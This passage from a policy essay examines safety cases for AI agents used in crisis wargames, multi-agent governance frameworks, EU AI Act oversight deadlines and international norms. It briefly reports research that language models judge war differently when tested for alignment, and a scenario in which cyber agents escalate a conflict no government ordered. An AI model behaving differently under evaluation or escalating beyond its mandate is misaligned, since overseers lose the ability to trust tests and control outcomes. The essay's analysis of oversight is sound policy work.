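| The 96 hours do not depend on one persona or one model | Repeat runs with several personas and at least two other models | Long blackouts that appear under one persona only |
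| A wrong figure in the shared summary does not reach the minister unnoticed | 20 runs with a planted error | An error that nobody catches |
| Officials can reject the result | A trial in which some officials get a brief with a known fault | Most of them approving it |
| The case covers this purchase and this version of the software | A signed record of both | A new version or a new use |

None of this evidence would be conclusive. Even if someone caught the planted error in all twenty runs, the true failure rate could still be one in seven. The ministry can accept that uncertainty here because, if the 96-hour figure is wrong, it has 96,000 litres of diesel that it could sell or use later, whereas patients die if a hospital runs out.

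A safety case for an adviser in a military crisis is much further off, because a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Testing a model in advance may also give the wrong answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes. If a model's judgement changes under test, good results are weak evidence of how it will advise a minister.

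Someone also has to decide what counts as safe enough. The supplier wants to sell the system and the office that commissioned it wants to use it, so neither should set the threshold.

### Human wargames do not meet this standard either

One objection to requiring safety cases for wargames with AI players is that governments have used human wargames for two centuries without them, though those games also have serious faults. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) discusses known failures of validity in human games, including adjudicators who in effect become the dominant player.

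One reply is that the two do different jobs. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, call it a category error to treat a game between AI models as a wargame, because wargaming is for studying how people think, not for finding the best strategy. Officials can learn about themselves from a game that is wrong about the neighbouring state. But this reply doesn't cover a ministry that uses a human game to decide how much diesel to buy, because that ministry is treating the game as a forecast. It should have to defend the 96 hours in the same way.

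There are better reasons for being stricter with the AI version. Players can ask a human umpire why the smelter refused, and the umpire may remember. A flawed model also spoils every game that any ministry plays with it, rather than the single game a flawed umpire would spoil. And a hundred runs produce percentages, which look more like measurements than the results of one afternoon with twelve officials.

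The standard should probably depend on how a game is used, whether its players are people or AI agents. Matlin's rule is too broad if "inform" covers a minister who gets an idea about exemptions from one strange run. Requiring an audited case for that might drive officials to a private chatbot that keeps no log. Human games could adopt some of the lighter remedies discussed in *Thumb on the scale*, such as stating the adjudicator's confidence in a ruling and having a red team attack the adjudication. The American policy group ARI wants the US Department of War to set up a crisis simulation centre with measures of effectiveness and compulsory data sharing, which could eventually show which kind of game deserves more trust.

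### When the agents belong to different organisations

The ministry can write a safety case for its own four agents, but not for the real grid operator's agent or one that the neighbouring state runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, addresses this problem. It sorts systems into three tiers by how much common authority exists over the agents.

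Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent and can change or switch off any of them, as the ministry can in its simulation. Under **federated governance**, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. If the ministry, the grid operator and the hospitals did this, the ministry could no longer switch off the hospitals' agent, and each organisation would have reasons to exaggerate its needs. In **open environments**, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. An agent from the neighbouring state might reach the ministry this way.

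Under the framework, an organisation works out which tier its system belongs to, chooses controls it can apply there, decides whether to deploy at all, and keeps monitoring the system afterwards. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and show policymakers where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations. They base the framework on existing research and on consultation with ten people about industry practice. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail, and warn that some oversight techniques rely on features of today's models that may not last.

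The framework also mainly covers interactions between agents, and excludes cases where a person breaks the agreed rules. It therefore doesn't cover an official who launders a decision, and a minister who approves by reflex is at best a borderline case. A ministry could apply every control in the framework and still have both problems.

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes recommendations for a wider group that includes developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators. It calls for standard identities for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, early incident reporting, and liability, insurance and procurement rules that reward good behaviour. The memo draws on a workshop with the Brookings Institution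 in Paris and on lessons from financial markets, self-driving vehicles and legal systems, so it relies more on expert judgement than on experiments.

Registries would be particularly useful against model monoculture if they listed each agent's underlying model. The ministry could then see that the grid operator's supposedly independent forecast came from the same model as its own. Automatic containment, which can isolate a misbehaving agent within a second, is useful in an online market but riskier in a crisis. If it isolates the agent that is balancing the grid, it could cause the blackout the ministry fears.

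### What European law requires today

European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but most of that requirement has not yet taken effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out.

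High-risk uses under the Act include safety components in the supply of electricity and heating, and systems that dispatch emergency services. An agent that disconnects districts would probably qualify as high-risk, but a simulation that only informs the minister probably would not, even if the minister always follows it. This is because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and a ministry can hand over much of a decision to a system without changing its stated purpose.

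A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, with enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

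Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Annex III rules were delayed by 16 months, but the duties, including human oversight, stayed the same. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendment more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so neither more time nor stricter oversight would resolve the objection.

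The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the risks of interactions between agents. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz call it the first governance framework to acknowledge these risks, and welcome its expectation that providers reduce them throughout a model's life. But the Code applies to the companies that provide the models, not to a ministry that connects four agents and an adjudicator. Following it also doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, according to the European Parliament briefing.

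The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore run its own version of WarMatrix, or let agents advise its commanders, without the Act requiring human oversight. The Act would apply if a civil ministry used the same software to manage the power grid.

### The case for international rules

Military agents are also the most likely to meet agents from another country. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use agents for cyber defence and attack. The attacker's agent learns that bolder attacks get further, the defender's learns that striking back works better than blocking, and the two escalate into a conflict that neither government ordered. The essay cites as a precedent the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms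 reacting to each other helped cause a 15-minute crash in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Stock exchanges can now pause trading and cancel trades, but the effects of a cyberattack on a hospital can't be reversed that way.

The three researchers point out that developers mostly test their own agents, and that no framework requires or even enables them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. They propose that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the international network of AI safety institutes coordinate neutral, secure test sites where models from different companies can interact. They also want a "social contract" of norms for how agents should treat each other.

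The test sites could work for commercial models, including those on which a ministry builds its agents. They are less likely to work for the cyber agents in the essay's example, because a state that submitted its agent would show rivals how it responds to an attack. Norms that other states can observe from outside, such as a minimum delay before an agent retaliates, may be more practical. The essay relies mainly on scenarios and experiments with small groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded it, along with much of the other advocacy on the subject.

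One international norm already exists. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, and it does not cover an AI system that supplies the warning a president acts on.
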